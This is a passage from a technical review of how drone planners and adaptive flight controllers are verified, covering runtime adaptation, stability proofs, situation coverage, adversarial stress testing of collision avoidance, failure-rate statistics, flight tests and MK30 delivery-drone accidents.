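Zudaire and colleagues flew several missions from the robotics literature on real and simulated drones, so the method works outside simulation. Its guarantee covers the order of events, such as "go to cell 5" followed by "arrived at cell 5". It does not show that the drone has enough energy to reach the cell or can fly there in the wind, unless the operators include those limits in the model. Operators also have to write the new rules during the flight, which gives them less time to notice that one is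 missing.

### Adapting outside the designed conditions

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is meant for. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method for adapting a system when conditions fall outside that domain. The researchers tested it on a simulated ship, but the steps would be the same for a drone.

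Before deployment, engineers divide the domain into situations. In the ship example, a situation combines the density of two types of vessel (none, low or high for each) with the time to the nearest possible collision (short or long), giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. They use test data to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to every other one or to a failure. A model checker then calculates the probability of failure from each starting situation. If this probability breaks a requirement, the situation's criticality score is the size of the gap. For example, if the system must succeed with probability 0.96 and the model gives 0.85, the score is 0.11.

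During operation, SAVE works as follows:

1. It records the current situation and any failures, and updates the probabilities.
2. It rebuilds the model and checks the requirements again from the current situation.
3. If the model breaks a requirement, SAVE finds the situation with the worst score and treats it as a place where the ship must stop.
4. It repeats the check until the model meets every requirement or it reaches a limit on the number of blocked situations.
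5. It selects a controller that meets the requirements and is least likely to take the ship outside its domain.

The researchers created 20 variants of the model by randomly changing its probabilities. Without adaptation, all 20 broke at least one of the two requirements. With SAVE blocking up to four situations, 14 met both.

However, the requirements were very weak. One allowed any probability below 95% of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations, and the other allowed a probability of up to 99% of having too little time to avoid a collision. In two of the variants that SAVE could not repair, the worst score was 0.04999, meaning the model predicted a 99.999% probability of collision. The experiment shows that the procedure can bring a model within its stated limits. Limits suitable for a drone flying above people would be far stricter, and SAVE might then have to block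 many more situations.

Blocking a situation in the model also assumes that the vehicle can stop there safely. For the ship, this means an emergency stop, which the researchers plan to implement in later work. A multirotor can hover for a while, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air.

The accuracy of the new probabilities depends on the data used to estimate them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test observations of a situation ended in failure, a rate of 1%, and the true rate rises to 10% in unfamiliar weather. After 20 new observations with two failures, pooling all the data gives 12/1,020, or about 1.2%, because the old observations far outnumber the new ones. Discarding the old data gives the correct rate of 10% here, but with only 20 observations there is a 12% chance of seeing no failures.

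The running time depends mainly on model checking, which Vázquez and colleagues measured in seconds. In their test models every situation could lead to every other, so doubling the number of situations roughly quadruples the number of transitions. A drone flying at 20 m/s could wait a few seconds when choosing a route, but not when avoiding another aircraft.

### Adapting after damage

In the cases so far, a drone that did not adapt could fall back on behaviour that engineers had tested. After damage, that behaviour may be unsafe. Suppose the example drone loses a motor and can decelerate at only 2.5 m/s². If the planner keeps the old model, the drone will brake too late, as it did with the heavy parcel, and hit a wall at about 14 m/s. The flight controller that carries out the plan has a similar problem, because its commands no longer have the effects its designers expected.

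An aircraft can handle some damage without learning in flight. In gain scheduling, engineers store tested controller settings for each known condition, and the aircraft selects the matching set. An eight-rotor drone has 8 possible single-motor failures and 28 possible pairs, so 36 sets would cover them all. Motor failure is therefore a weaker reason for learning in flight than wing damage, which can occur anywhere on the wing and to any degree. Jacklin argues that gain scheduling cannot cover such damage because it would need infinitely many sets.

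Alexander and colleagues divide an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. They see the main value of adaptation as enlarging the abnormal but safe region. An adaptive controller should therefore match a conventional controller wherever the conventional one is safe, and remain safe in some conditions where the conventional one is not. Past some level of damage, no controller can help, so they would judge an adaptive controller by how close to that level it can keep the aircraft flying.

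The aircraft also has to detect when it needs to adapt. It usually cannot sense damage directly, so it has to infer it from the way it flies. If it misclassifies a gust as a broken wing, it may adapt when nothing is wrong.

### Tests for convergence and stability

Jacklin argues that assuring an adaptive controller consists of showing that its learning converges stably on correct values and does so fast enough. Stability means that the aircraft returns towards its intended state after a disturbance.

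The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function V(x), where x is the deviation from the intended state. V behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is positive everywhere except at the bottom, and the engineer shows that it never rises:

V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and dV/dt ≤ 0

Jacklin objects that Lyapunov stability proofs do not guarantee how fast an adaptive system learns, and slow learning may be useless after damage. Suppose a controller reduces a deviation x at a rate dx/dt = −kx. With V = x², dV/dt = −2kx², which is never positive if k is positive, so the controller is stable. The proof holds for any positive k, but the deviation halves in 0.7 seconds when k is 1 per second and in 69 seconds when k is 0.01 per second. The proof also needs a model of the aircraft. If damage reverses the effect of a control, k becomes negative and the deviation grows.

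Faster learning can also make the controller react to sensor noise, which makes the aircraft oscillate. When the aircraft is flying well, there is almost no error left to learn from, and the algorithm may start fitting its parameters to noise. Engineers can make the algorithm stop learning when the error is small, or add small deliberate movements that keep the data informative but make the flight less steady.

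Simulation can reveal these effects, but only for the combinations of parameters that engineers have time to try. Jacklin also suggests testing the learning algorithm on an artificial aircraft model whose correct parameters engineers already know. Other tools work in flight, including one that estimates how much confidence to place in a neural network's output. Another, which NASA developed for the X-38 spacecraft, moves the elevator and rudder slightly and calculates from the response how close the aircraft is to instability.

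Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, tested a learning controller on a real Cessna Citation II business jet. The controller began with no model of the aircraft. It moved the controls in a set pattern for about 20 seconds to learn how the jet responded, then learned to follow commands to pitch or roll at a given rate. In early trials the researchers fixed the controller's parameters after training, and in later ones it kept learning throughout.

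| Trials | Number | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first success with continuous learning | 10 | 5 |
| Later trials, flaps and landing gear set beforehand | 20 | 20 |
| Landing gear lowered, or flaps moved to 15°, during learning | 4 | 4 |
| Flaps moved to 40° during learning | 2 | 0 |

In two of the early failures the controller learned parameters with the wrong sign, and in at least one it gave reversed commands. The failures with 40° flaps are more relevant to damage. The controller worked, with slight oscillation, when the flaps were at 40° before it began to learn, but failed when they moved there while it was in use. Damage also changes an aircraft partway through a flight, usually more suddenly than flaps do.

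The team used flaps and landing gear as an indirect test of adapting to failures. It did not test an engine failure or performance in turbulence. The 20-second learning period would be far too long for a drone that had lost control, since an object dropped from 100 m reaches the ground in about 5 seconds. A usable system would have to start from a good model of the healthy drone and correct that model quickly.

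### Whether to allow learning in flight

Supporters of learning in flight argue that developers cannot foresee every kind of damage, so a system that learns from what has happened should save aircraft that a fixed one would lose. Alexander and colleagues find this intuitive but call it a hypothesis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite some practical support for it, a case in which Rockwell Collins used adaptive control to land a small unmanned F/A-18 with a damaged wing. They also believe that engineers could certify adaptive systems without major changes to the regulatory framework by relying more on mathematical analysis and less on testing.

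Jacklin is more doubtful. A developer can write all the documents the software standard requires, but nobody has agreed how to judge whether they are adequate for a system that learns. A controller with enough authority to save a damaged aircraft can also make an undamaged one unflyable if it malfunctions. Jacklin reports that engineers generally prefer a conventional controller wherever one performs acceptably. According to Konatala and colleagues, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace by 2024.

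Much of the dispute is about how often the system would adapt when it should not. Suppose damage that a fixed controller cannot handle occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, and learning saves 80% of the drones damaged this way. Learning then prevents 8 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour. Suppose also that the drone wrongly detects damage once in 1,000 hours, and that learning crashes one in 20 of these healthy drones. This causes 5 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour, so learning prevents more crashes than it causes. With a false detection every 100 hours, it would cause about six times as many crashes as it prevents.

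A fallback controller would reduce the harm from false detections, because it could take over if learning went wrong on a healthy drone. But after severe damage, there may be no usable fallback. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that when learning changes the control settings directly, engineers may be unable to define safe limits or a backup, so the case for safety may rest entirely on analysis done before flight.

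For a planner, the objection is weaker if a fixed, verified program checks each plan. The planner could then learn which routes save energy or which customers are slow to collect their parcels, and learning something wrong would waste time without making the drone unsafe. But the checker relies on a model of how the drone brakes and how much energy it uses. That model has to change too after damage, and the checker is the part engineers least want to change in flight. A cautious compromise would allow only increases in the model's estimates of stopping distance and energy use, and have the drone land at the nearest site it can still reach.

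## Searching in simulation for situations in which the planner fails

In simulation, engineers can run the real planning software, with its delays and sensor inputs, through far more flights than they could conduct with real drones. Choosing which flights to simulate is the hard part, because a competent planner fails in very few of them.

### Why covering the code is not enough

Software testers often measure their progress by code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. Certification standards for airborne software require such measures. Coverage is informative for a rule set because each rule has its own branch. Once tests have run every branch of PX4's battery rule, the testers have seen the drone warn, return and land at least once each.

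A search-based planner consists largely of one loop, which proposes a waypoint, simulates the rest of the flight, scores it and repeats. A single delivery on a calm day may run every line of that loop thousands of times, reaching full code coverage. The next delivery, in a storm beside a no-fly zone, runs the same lines but produces a route that no test has produced. The two flights differ only in the wind, the map and the battery charge, which code coverage does not measure. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that neural coverage, which measures how much of a neural network the tests have activated, gives only limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

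### Counting situations instead

Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that testing has included. Testers choose the factors that matter and divide each into levels. For a delivery drone, eight factors might be wind speed, wind direction, visibility, payload, battery charge, nearby traffic, obstacle density and link quality. With five levels each, they give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At a minute per simulation, one computer would need about nine months to run them all.

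A common compromise is to cover every pair of levels, such as strong wind with a heavy parcel. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, which makes 700 combinations to cover. Each flight covers 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen flights are enough.

These flights can easily miss a failure that depends on three factors. If the drone fails only with a strong headwind, a heavy parcel and a low battery, one combination in 125 triggers the failure, and forty flights chosen at random would miss it nearly three-quarters of the time. Full three-way coverage would have to include 7,000 different combinations of three settings.

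Levels also hide variation. If one level is "wind of 5 to 10 m/s", a flight at 6 m/s counts as covering it, even if the drone fails at 9.5 m/s. When testing a rule set, testers can put the boundary between levels at the threshold in the rule, but a planner changes its behaviour at points that nobody wrote down, so any boundary they choose is partly a guess.

### A drone in a mine

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, applied situation coverage to a simulated quadcopter surveying a mine. The simulation uses laser scans of a mine recreated in a research laboratory. A full description of the mine, including dust, temperature, methane, machinery and wall materials, would give thousands of combinations, so they began with five factors of two levels each:

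| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Route | with or without a corner |
| Obstacle on the path | yes or no |
| Waypoints | all in open space, or at least one near a wall |
| Lighting | normal or total darkness |
| Person at the entrance | present or absent |

This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. The program picks a situation at random, marks it in a grid, simulates the flight and checks two requirements throughout. The drone must never collide with anything, and when it detects a person within a set distance, it must slow down and avoid them. The program logs the place and time of every violation and continues until it meets a stopping condition.

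In total darkness, the drone followed its route for a while using its depth camera and turned a corner, but then hit a bar. Proma and colleagues also planted three faults to see whether the method would detect them. When they delayed the detection of people by three seconds, the drone failed to slow down. When they simulated a false collision every 20 seconds, it hit a real wall. When they enlarged the distance at which the drone counted a waypoint as reached, it went off course and crashed. The method caught all three faults, but a method that detects only half of such faults would still catch all three one time in eight.

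The coverage figure is the number of situations tested divided by the total. Random selection repeats some situations, so 32 flights would cover about 64% of the grid on average, and covering all of it would take about 130. Even 100% would mean only that the drone had flown at least once in each of the 32 situations. The grid does not distinguish between an obstacle in the middle of a corridor and one just around a corner, or show which situations are common or dangerous. Situation coverage is best for revealing what the testers have left out, but they need a search to find the worst case within a situation.

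### Breeding difficult encounters

An evolutionary search starts with random situations, keeps those that come closest to failure and varies them. Zou (2016), in *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms*, used one to test ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for larger drones. The official code was not public, so he wrote his own version from the technical reports. Nine numbers describe each encounter, including both aircraft's speeds and how closely they would pass if neither manoeuvred. The search works as follows:

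1. It generates 100 random encounters.
2. It simulates each encounter 100 times with different random disturbances. Each run scores 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft, or zero if a near collision occurs. The encounter's fitness is the average score.
3. It repeatedly draws two encounters at random and keeps the fitter one as a parent.
4. It creates new encounters by exchanging some numbers between parents and changing others slightly.
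5. It returns to step 2 with the new encounters and stops after 30 generations.

Zou ran the evolutionary search five times and compared it with five random searches of the same size, 3,000 encounters each. The worst encounter in each random search ended in a near collision in 83–88% of its simulations, compared with 92–97% for the evolutionary searches. The most successful random search found two encounters with a near-collision rate above 80%, and the most successful evolutionary search found 1,744. Evolutionary search was also faster, because a simulation stops as soon as a near collision occurs.

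In most of the worst encounters, one aircraft slowly overtook another while one climbed and the other descended. Zou suggests that the closing speed was so low that the system detected little risk until a small disturbance left it no time to react. He then excluded these encounters by giving them a fitness of zero and searched again through 60,000 encounters. With populations of 500 or 1,000, the evolutionary search found rates of 96–99%. A deterministic method, which had done slightly better than evolution in the first experiment, never exceeded 88%, because the exclusion had left gaps in the scores that it could not handle. But a typical encounter from the second evolutionary search was very similar to the excluded ones, with an angle between the aircraft just over the 15° limit Zou had set. A tester who counts every bad encounter as a separate fault will therefore count some faults many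 times.

The contrast was sharper with ORCA-3D, a method in which each drone makes half of the velocity change needed to avoid another. In 500,000 random encounters between 2 and 11 drones, no two drones came within the separation limit of 20 m horizontally and vertically. Zou then ran five evolutionary searches of 100,000 encounters each with two aims, to bring the drones close together and to involve as few of them as possible. The searches kept an encounter if no other was at least as good on both aims and better on one. Three searches found violations of the separation limit. In the simplest, two drones forced a third below them to descend towards a fourth that was climbing.

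The other two searches found nothing, even though the fault was present. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, and Zou says the method can find faults but cannot confirm their absence.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

An evolutionary search may return a failure that would never happen in practice, such as one that requires both aircraft to swerve at the last second. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this as a Markov decision process, the framework behind ACAS X itself. Here the decision-maker is an adversary that chooses the disturbances, such as gusts or turns by other aircraft, and receives these rewards:

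- a fixed reward if the simulation ends in failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft
- log p for each disturbance along the way, where p is its probability (or probability density).

The penalty −d gives the search something to improve before it has found any failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the highest total is the most likely path to failure. For example, a drone might crash after one extreme gust, with a probability of 0.001, and nine ordinary seconds with a probability of 0.9 each. It might also crash after ten moderately unusual seconds with a probability of 0.3 each. The first path has a probability of 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the second 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the first is about 66 times more likely and gets the higher total.

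Lee and colleagues use a tree search much like the one in the medical-delivery planner, but its branches are disturbances instead of waypoints. The search keeps the best path found so far.

The simulator contained an FAA prototype of ACAS X as a sealed program, and the search could not read or set the program's internal state. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search therefore chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to any point by replaying the seeds, and engineers can replay a failure in the same way.

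The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The team chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not failure rates. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no near collisions.

The most useful discovery involved three aircraft that received conflicting coordination messages. The system told all three to fly at the same vertical speed, so they converged without any increase in vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it. Most failures with two aircraft occurred only when several unlucky events coincided, such as the aircraft crossing in altitude while a pilot was still reacting.

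Which failure is most likely depends on the probabilities in the simulator. In some of the encounters, a pilot suddenly climbed or descended towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these encounters are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert that the simulation did not include.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Neither search gives the probability that the planner will fail on an ordinary flight. Katz and colleagues point out that if near collisions have a probability of 10⁻⁹, testers would have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate it directly. Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess. If p(x) is the real probability of situation x and q(x) the probability with which the tester simulates it, the estimate from N simulations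 is

(1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the simulations that fail

If a drone crashes only in a severe gust, and the gust occurs on one flight in 10,000 and causes a crash on one in ten of those flights, the true crash probability is 10⁻⁵ per flight. A tester who runs 10,000 ordinary simulations will most likely see no crash. If the tester puts the gust into half of them, about 500 will end in a crash. Each crash is then weighted by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the extra gusts, which gives an estimate of 500 × 0.0002/10,000 = 10⁻⁵, matching the true probability. The typical error is about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million flights for the same precision, over 5,000 times as many.

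Gains are usually smaller in practice, because the tester has to guess where failures occur. If the drone also crashed in calm air on one flight in 100,000, the true probability would be twice as high, but the 5,000 calm simulations would have only a 5% chance of including such a crash. The estimate would usually be half the true value, and the tester couldn't detect the error from the results.

The cross-entropy method removes some of the guesswork from choosing q(x). The computer simulates a batch of situations, selects those closest to failure, shifts q(x) towards them and repeats. After several rounds, it makes the estimate with the final q(x) and the same weights. The method can still settle on one kind of failure and miss another, so testers can first use evolutionary search or adaptive stress testing to look for other kinds.

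### Competitions to make a drone fail

Since 2024, researchers have competed to find failures in PX4-Avoidance, software that uses cameras to steer a drone around obstacles. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first contest, held at a workshop on automated software testing. ICST, a software-testing conference, became a second venue in 2025. The drone, its software and its mission are fixed, and the competing tools can only choose the size and position of box-shaped obstacles, which must not overlap and must fit within a 70 m by 40 m area.

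Each tool may run a limited number of full simulations, 200 in 2024 and 100 in the later contests. The organisers then simulate its chosen tests three times each, because the results vary. A run earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 m of an obstacle, 2 if it comes within 1 m and 1 if it comes within 1.5 m. The score for a test is

10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

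A three-minute flight that always passes within 0.25 m of an obstacle scores 4.2 with two obstacles and 1.9 with three. The formula favours simple tests because almost any drone will fail if the tester surrounds it with boxes. In 2025 the tools' final ranking was based three-quarters on failures and one quarter on variety. In 2026 it was based half on failures, a quarter on variety in the obstacles and a quarter on variety in the resulting flight paths.

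Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, recalculated the scores on three missions from the published results and added their own new tool, which had not competed. The organisers simulated up to 20 tests per mission. A test counts as a failure here if the smallest distance in each of its three runs averages less than 1.5 m.

| Year | Tool | Failures confirmed | Ranking value (lower is better) |
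|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | New tool of Shrinah and colleagues | 58 | 4.75 |
| 2025 | Pseudo-Random | 24 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | Evolv-1 | 20 | 10.75 |
| 2025 | PALM | 40 | 15 |
| 2026 | Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 | 5.5 |
| 2026 | New tool of Shrinah and colleagues | 58 | 6.5 |
| 2026 | TLQD | 21 | 8.25 |
| 2026 | Surrealist | 21 | 9.75 |

The six entrants in 2025 produced 102 confirmed failures in total, and the three in 2026 produced 85. PALM found the most failures in 2025 but ranked low, probably because its tests used many obstacles.

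The best entrant of 2025, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025), sampled obstacle layouts from a restricted range and estimated each flight path with a simplified simulator that ran about ten times faster than the full simulation. The simplified simulator used the same planner as the full one, so it could predict which layouts would bring the drone close to an obstacle.

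The new tool replaces this program with a neural network, trained on 2,716 random layouts, that predicts the smallest distance directly. The tool spends 100 rounds collecting layouts with the lowest predicted distances and another 100 making the collection more varied before it runs the full simulator. The planner failed in 375 of 900 full simulations (42%), compared with about 10% of the random layouts used for training. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage, because the random layouts came from a different and simpler mission and the training simulations did not count towards the tool's simulation budget.

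Different obstacles did not always produce different failures. In 2026 the new tool had the most varied obstacles on all three missions but ranked third or fourth out of four for variety in flight paths. TLQD confirmed far fewer failures, but its flight paths varied much more. A developer who wants to know how many separate weaknesses the software has may learn more from TLQD's 21 failures than from 58 failures that are nearly the same.

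The scoring also does not count a flight as a failure when the drone takes too long. In 73 of those 900 simulations, the drone had not finished its mission after 500 seconds. A delivery drone that hesitated for that long could run out of battery.

### Judging a planner when no single answer is right

When a drone follows a set of rules, a tester can work out the correct response in advance and compare it with what the drone does. But a planner may have dozens of acceptable routes past the same obstacle, so the tester needs other ways to recognise a failure.

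Testers usually identify failures by checking limits that every acceptable plan must respect, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, an energy reserve or a maximum flight time. These checks work for any route, but a broken limit does not always mean that the planner made a mistake. Lee and colleagues were unsure whether some of the three-aircraft encounters had any satisfactory way out. To find out whether the planner was at fault, a tester can give a slower program unlimited time and perfect information about the encounter. If that program finds a safe route from the same starting point, the planner could have done better.

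Comparing the planner with a reference also separates hard situations from bad decisions. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and searched for disturbances that led to a near collision in only one of them. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the roles, it found 39 on which only TCAS failed. In some of the ACAS X failures, TCAS had alerted earlier, which is part of the trade-off ACAS X makes for fewer unnecessary alerts. Developers can compare a new version of a planner with the old one in the same way. The method cannot detect a failure that both planners share.

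A tester can also make a change that should not alter the outcome, or should alter it in only one direction. Closing airspace that the best route does not enter should not make that route worse. If a drone can reach home with 210 Wh, it should still be able to with 230 Wh. Software testers call these metamorphic relations. The tester only has to know how two results should compare, not which route is right.

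Rotating or moving a whole mission, including its obstacles, seems an obvious relation of this kind. Shrinah and colleagues relied on it to reuse a network trained on one straight flight. The network's typical error was 0.50 m on new layouts for that flight and 0.71 m on one competition mission. On the other two missions, where the drone passes through the obstacle area more than once, it was 1.35 and 1.46 m, nearly as large as the 1.5 m limit itself. The obstacles looked the same after rotation, but in the full mission the drone could meet them again on a later leg. Shrinah and colleagues add that the drone's speed, heading and controller state on arrival may also matter. A tester who uses rotation has to rotate all of these, and the wind, before treating a difference as a fault. Each version also needs several runs, because random variation can produce differences too.

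### Whether the simulator is right

A failure in simulation can come from the planner, from an error in the tester's copy of it or from the simulator. Zou could not fully separate these causes for ACAS Xu. Searching makes the problem worse than random testing does, because it pushes the simulator towards extreme conditions, where engineers usually have the least flight data to check it against. A search also cannot find failures that the simulator cannot produce, such as a gust blowing the drone into a building when the simulator does not include gusts around buildings.

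Simplifying a simulation can make its results too harsh or too lenient. Leaving out traffic alerts made the simulation by Lee and colleagues harsher than reality. But its sensors had no noise and its pilots always obeyed advisories after a fixed delay, and both simplifications made ACAS X look better.

The simulated traffic also needs checking. Katz and colleagues explain that engineers usually fit two statistical models to radar tracks, one for how encounters begin and one for how the aircraft's motion changes from moment to moment. When there is too little data, as there may be for new types of aircraft, engineers have to rely on expert judgement. Zou notes that the radar data behind the early ACAS models came almost entirely from crewed aircraft, so it is unclear how well those models represent encounters between drones.

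Engineers usually replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. In software-in-the-loop tests, the drone's software runs on an ordinary computer and controls a simulated aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, it runs on the drone's own flight computer, which can reveal delays that would not appear on a faster desktop computer. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes both as ways to test PX4 without risking a real vehicle.

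Testers then use flights to check how far they can trust the simulator. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns and used the data to update and validate their simulation tools. Because the aircraft had to stay safely separated, the flights could not reproduce the near collisions found in simulation, but they could check what those predictions were based on, such as sensor errors and the aircraft's response. For a drone avoiding fixed obstacles, testers can fly the dangerous case itself by making the obstacles virtual, as the NASA team did with its buildings.

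For the example drone, the most important measurement would be its stopping distance. If the simulator predicts 50 m from 20 m/s but the real drone needs 53 m, a flight that stops 2 m from a wall in simulation would crash in reality. Correcting the simulator's deceleration from 5 to about 4.65 m/s² and running the search again is better than counting every clearance below 3 m as a failure, because at 10 m/s the same weakness in the brakes adds less than 1 m to the stopping distance. The flights used to make the correction cannot also test it, so the team needs to keep some flights back, preferably at other speeds and with other loads, and check whether the corrected simulator predicts their stopping distances.

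## What flight tests and flight hours can show

Flights can expose problems that a simulator leaves out, but a crash can destroy the drone and hurt someone. Engineers therefore start with flights in which a failure would do little harm, and widen the limits in steps. A new drone might first hover on a tether while the team tests its motors, its sensors and the command that cuts power. A tethered drone can't fly far, so the first real test of the planner comes later, over an empty range with a safety pilot ready to take over. The team then moves on to faster flights, stronger winds, heavier loads and flights beyond the pilot's sight.

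Each step also lets the team check its predictions for the next one. If weak brakes would add 3 m to the example drone's stopping distance from 20 m/s, they will already add 1.7 m from 15 m/s, so the team can correct the model before trying full speed. Tests of a planner need to cover a wider range of situations as well as higher speeds, because a planner may plan well around two obstacles and badly around twenty.

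### Landing a helicopter where nobody has prepared the ground

In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu examined whether the US Navy's usual test process could clear an autonomous aircraft. They studied a UH-1 helicopter that Aurora Flight Sciences, Jewell's employer, had fitted with a decision program and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The program had to choose a spot in an unprepared landing zone and land there, a task the Navy reserves for qualified pilots.

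Those pilots check the zone's size, slope, wind and elevation, as well as their escape route and spare engine power. The program covered all of these except elevation and engine power. Its contract required a clear circle 10 m in radius, another 10 m between the circle and any obstacle, and a slope below 3°. The program also had to detect a case 18 inches (46 cm) across and break off the landing if something entered the zone.

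Navy aircraft go through two rounds of flight testing. Developmental tests check whether the aircraft meets the contract's requirements under controlled conditions, and operational tests assess whether it suits its mission under realistic conditions. Costello and colleagues retrospectively applied both standards to 21 flights from 2017 and 2018, all with the same safety pilot on board.

| | Developmental | Operational |
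|---|---|---|
| Landing zones | Arranged by the test team in Virginia | Chosen by Marines in the Californian desert |
| Criterion | At least 25 landings, with none aborted by the pilot for breaking a requirement | Decisions that match a qualified pilot's |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 (the flight-by-flight figures add up to 47) |
| Result | Pass | Unsuitable |

In the developmental flights, the helicopter broke off its approach when a tester drove a golf cart into the zone. But the program stopped searching as soon as it found a valid spot, even if a better one was nearby. The helicopter also strayed from one planned escape route because the plan did not properly match how it could manoeuvre.

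In the desert, Marines laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, but the program treated the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot. It also rejected zones because of small shrubs and tumbleweeds that the rotor's downwash would have blown away. On one flight, the safety pilot had to land by hand to deliver drinking water. Yet the program landed the aircraft in dust so thick that the pilot considered it a full brownout.

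Costello and colleagues judged that none of the program's decisions would have been unsafe. But senior officers who certify pilots agreed unanimously that the program could not make the decisions they entrust to a pilot, and the researchers concluded that the Navy would not clear it. The result shows that a system can meet every requirement in its contract and still be unfit for its job. It does not show that autonomous landing cannot be achieved, because the program was a technology demonstration with deliberately large margins.

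Neither round included enough landings to measure safety. A controller that failed dangerously on one landing in ten would have a 7% chance of completing 25 landings without a dangerous failure. Even 79 landings without one rule out only dangerous failure rates above about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### How many hours without a failure

The same calculation works for flight hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

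e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

If a drone fails more than once per million hours on average, a trial of three million hours will produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. An operator therefore needs three million failure-free hours to show, with 95% confidence, that a drone fails less often than that. A fleet flying 1,000 hours a day would take about eight years to reach this total. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 13 years.

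The drone also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A drone that fails on average once per million hours has a 5% chance of flying three million hours without a failure, compared with 74% for one that fails once per ten million hours.

The calculation assumes that the software and conditions stay the same and that the hours represent future use. If only 2% of the three million hours were in winds above 10 m/s, the bound for strong winds is based on 60,000 hours and is one failure per 20,000 hours. If the operator then expands to a city where the wind is that strong 20% of the time, the record cannot rule out a failure rate there of one per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the target.

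Software updates are an even bigger problem. If the operator updates the planner every month, each version flies only about 30,000 hours. The bound for each version is then one failure per 10,000 hours, however many years the fleet has flown.

An adaptive planner's software may change on every flight. If each drone learns its own braking estimate, a fleet of a thousand drones will soon have a thousand different settings, and its combined flight hours will no longer be evidence about a single system. Limiting the estimate to a verified range helps, but only if the fleet has flown enough hours across that range. Flight hours with a fixed plan checker are easier to use as evidence after the planner changes, although the new planner may produce kinds of plans that the checker has rarely evaluated.

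### Carrying evidence across an update

Discarding all the flight hours from before a minor update seems too strict. Bayesian methods let the analyst keep some of them. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, based on earlier evidence, and revises it as the updated system is flown.

One method counts each old hour as a fraction w of a new hour. If neither version has failed, and the analyst initially treated all failure rates as equally likely, the upper bound becomes

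3/(w T_old + T_new)

With three million old hours and 30,000 new ones, the choice of w determines almost everything:

| Value of each old hour (w) | Upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The new flights provide little evidence about the right value of w, so engineers have to justify their choice by showing that the update left most of the ways the drone could fail unchanged.

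Another method, conservative Bayesian inference, makes that judgement more explicit. Suppose analysis and testing justify 99% confidence that an update introduced no new fault. If there is a fault, let r be the rate at which it causes failures. After 3,000 failure-free hours, the expected extra failure rate is about

0.01 × r × e^(−3,000r)

Nobody knows r, so the analyst uses the worst-case value, r = 1/3,000. A fault that caused failures more often would probably have caused one already, and one that caused them less often would add less risk. The extra rate is then at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The fleet would need three days to collect this evidence, compared with eight years if it started over.

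The shortcut depends on the 99% confidence. If the evidence supports only 90% confidence, the extra failure rate could be about ten times higher. The total also includes the old version's failure rate. The new hours must also include the conditions that would trigger a fault, so three days of dry-weather flying provide no evidence about a fault that appears only in rain.

### Accidents with Amazon's MK30

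Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has had several accidents that involved its software, its contingency landing or its planned path. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s cut power to all six propellers, four minutes apart, at heights of 217 ft (66 m) and 183 ft (56 m) over the company's test range in Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, attributed one of the crashes to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

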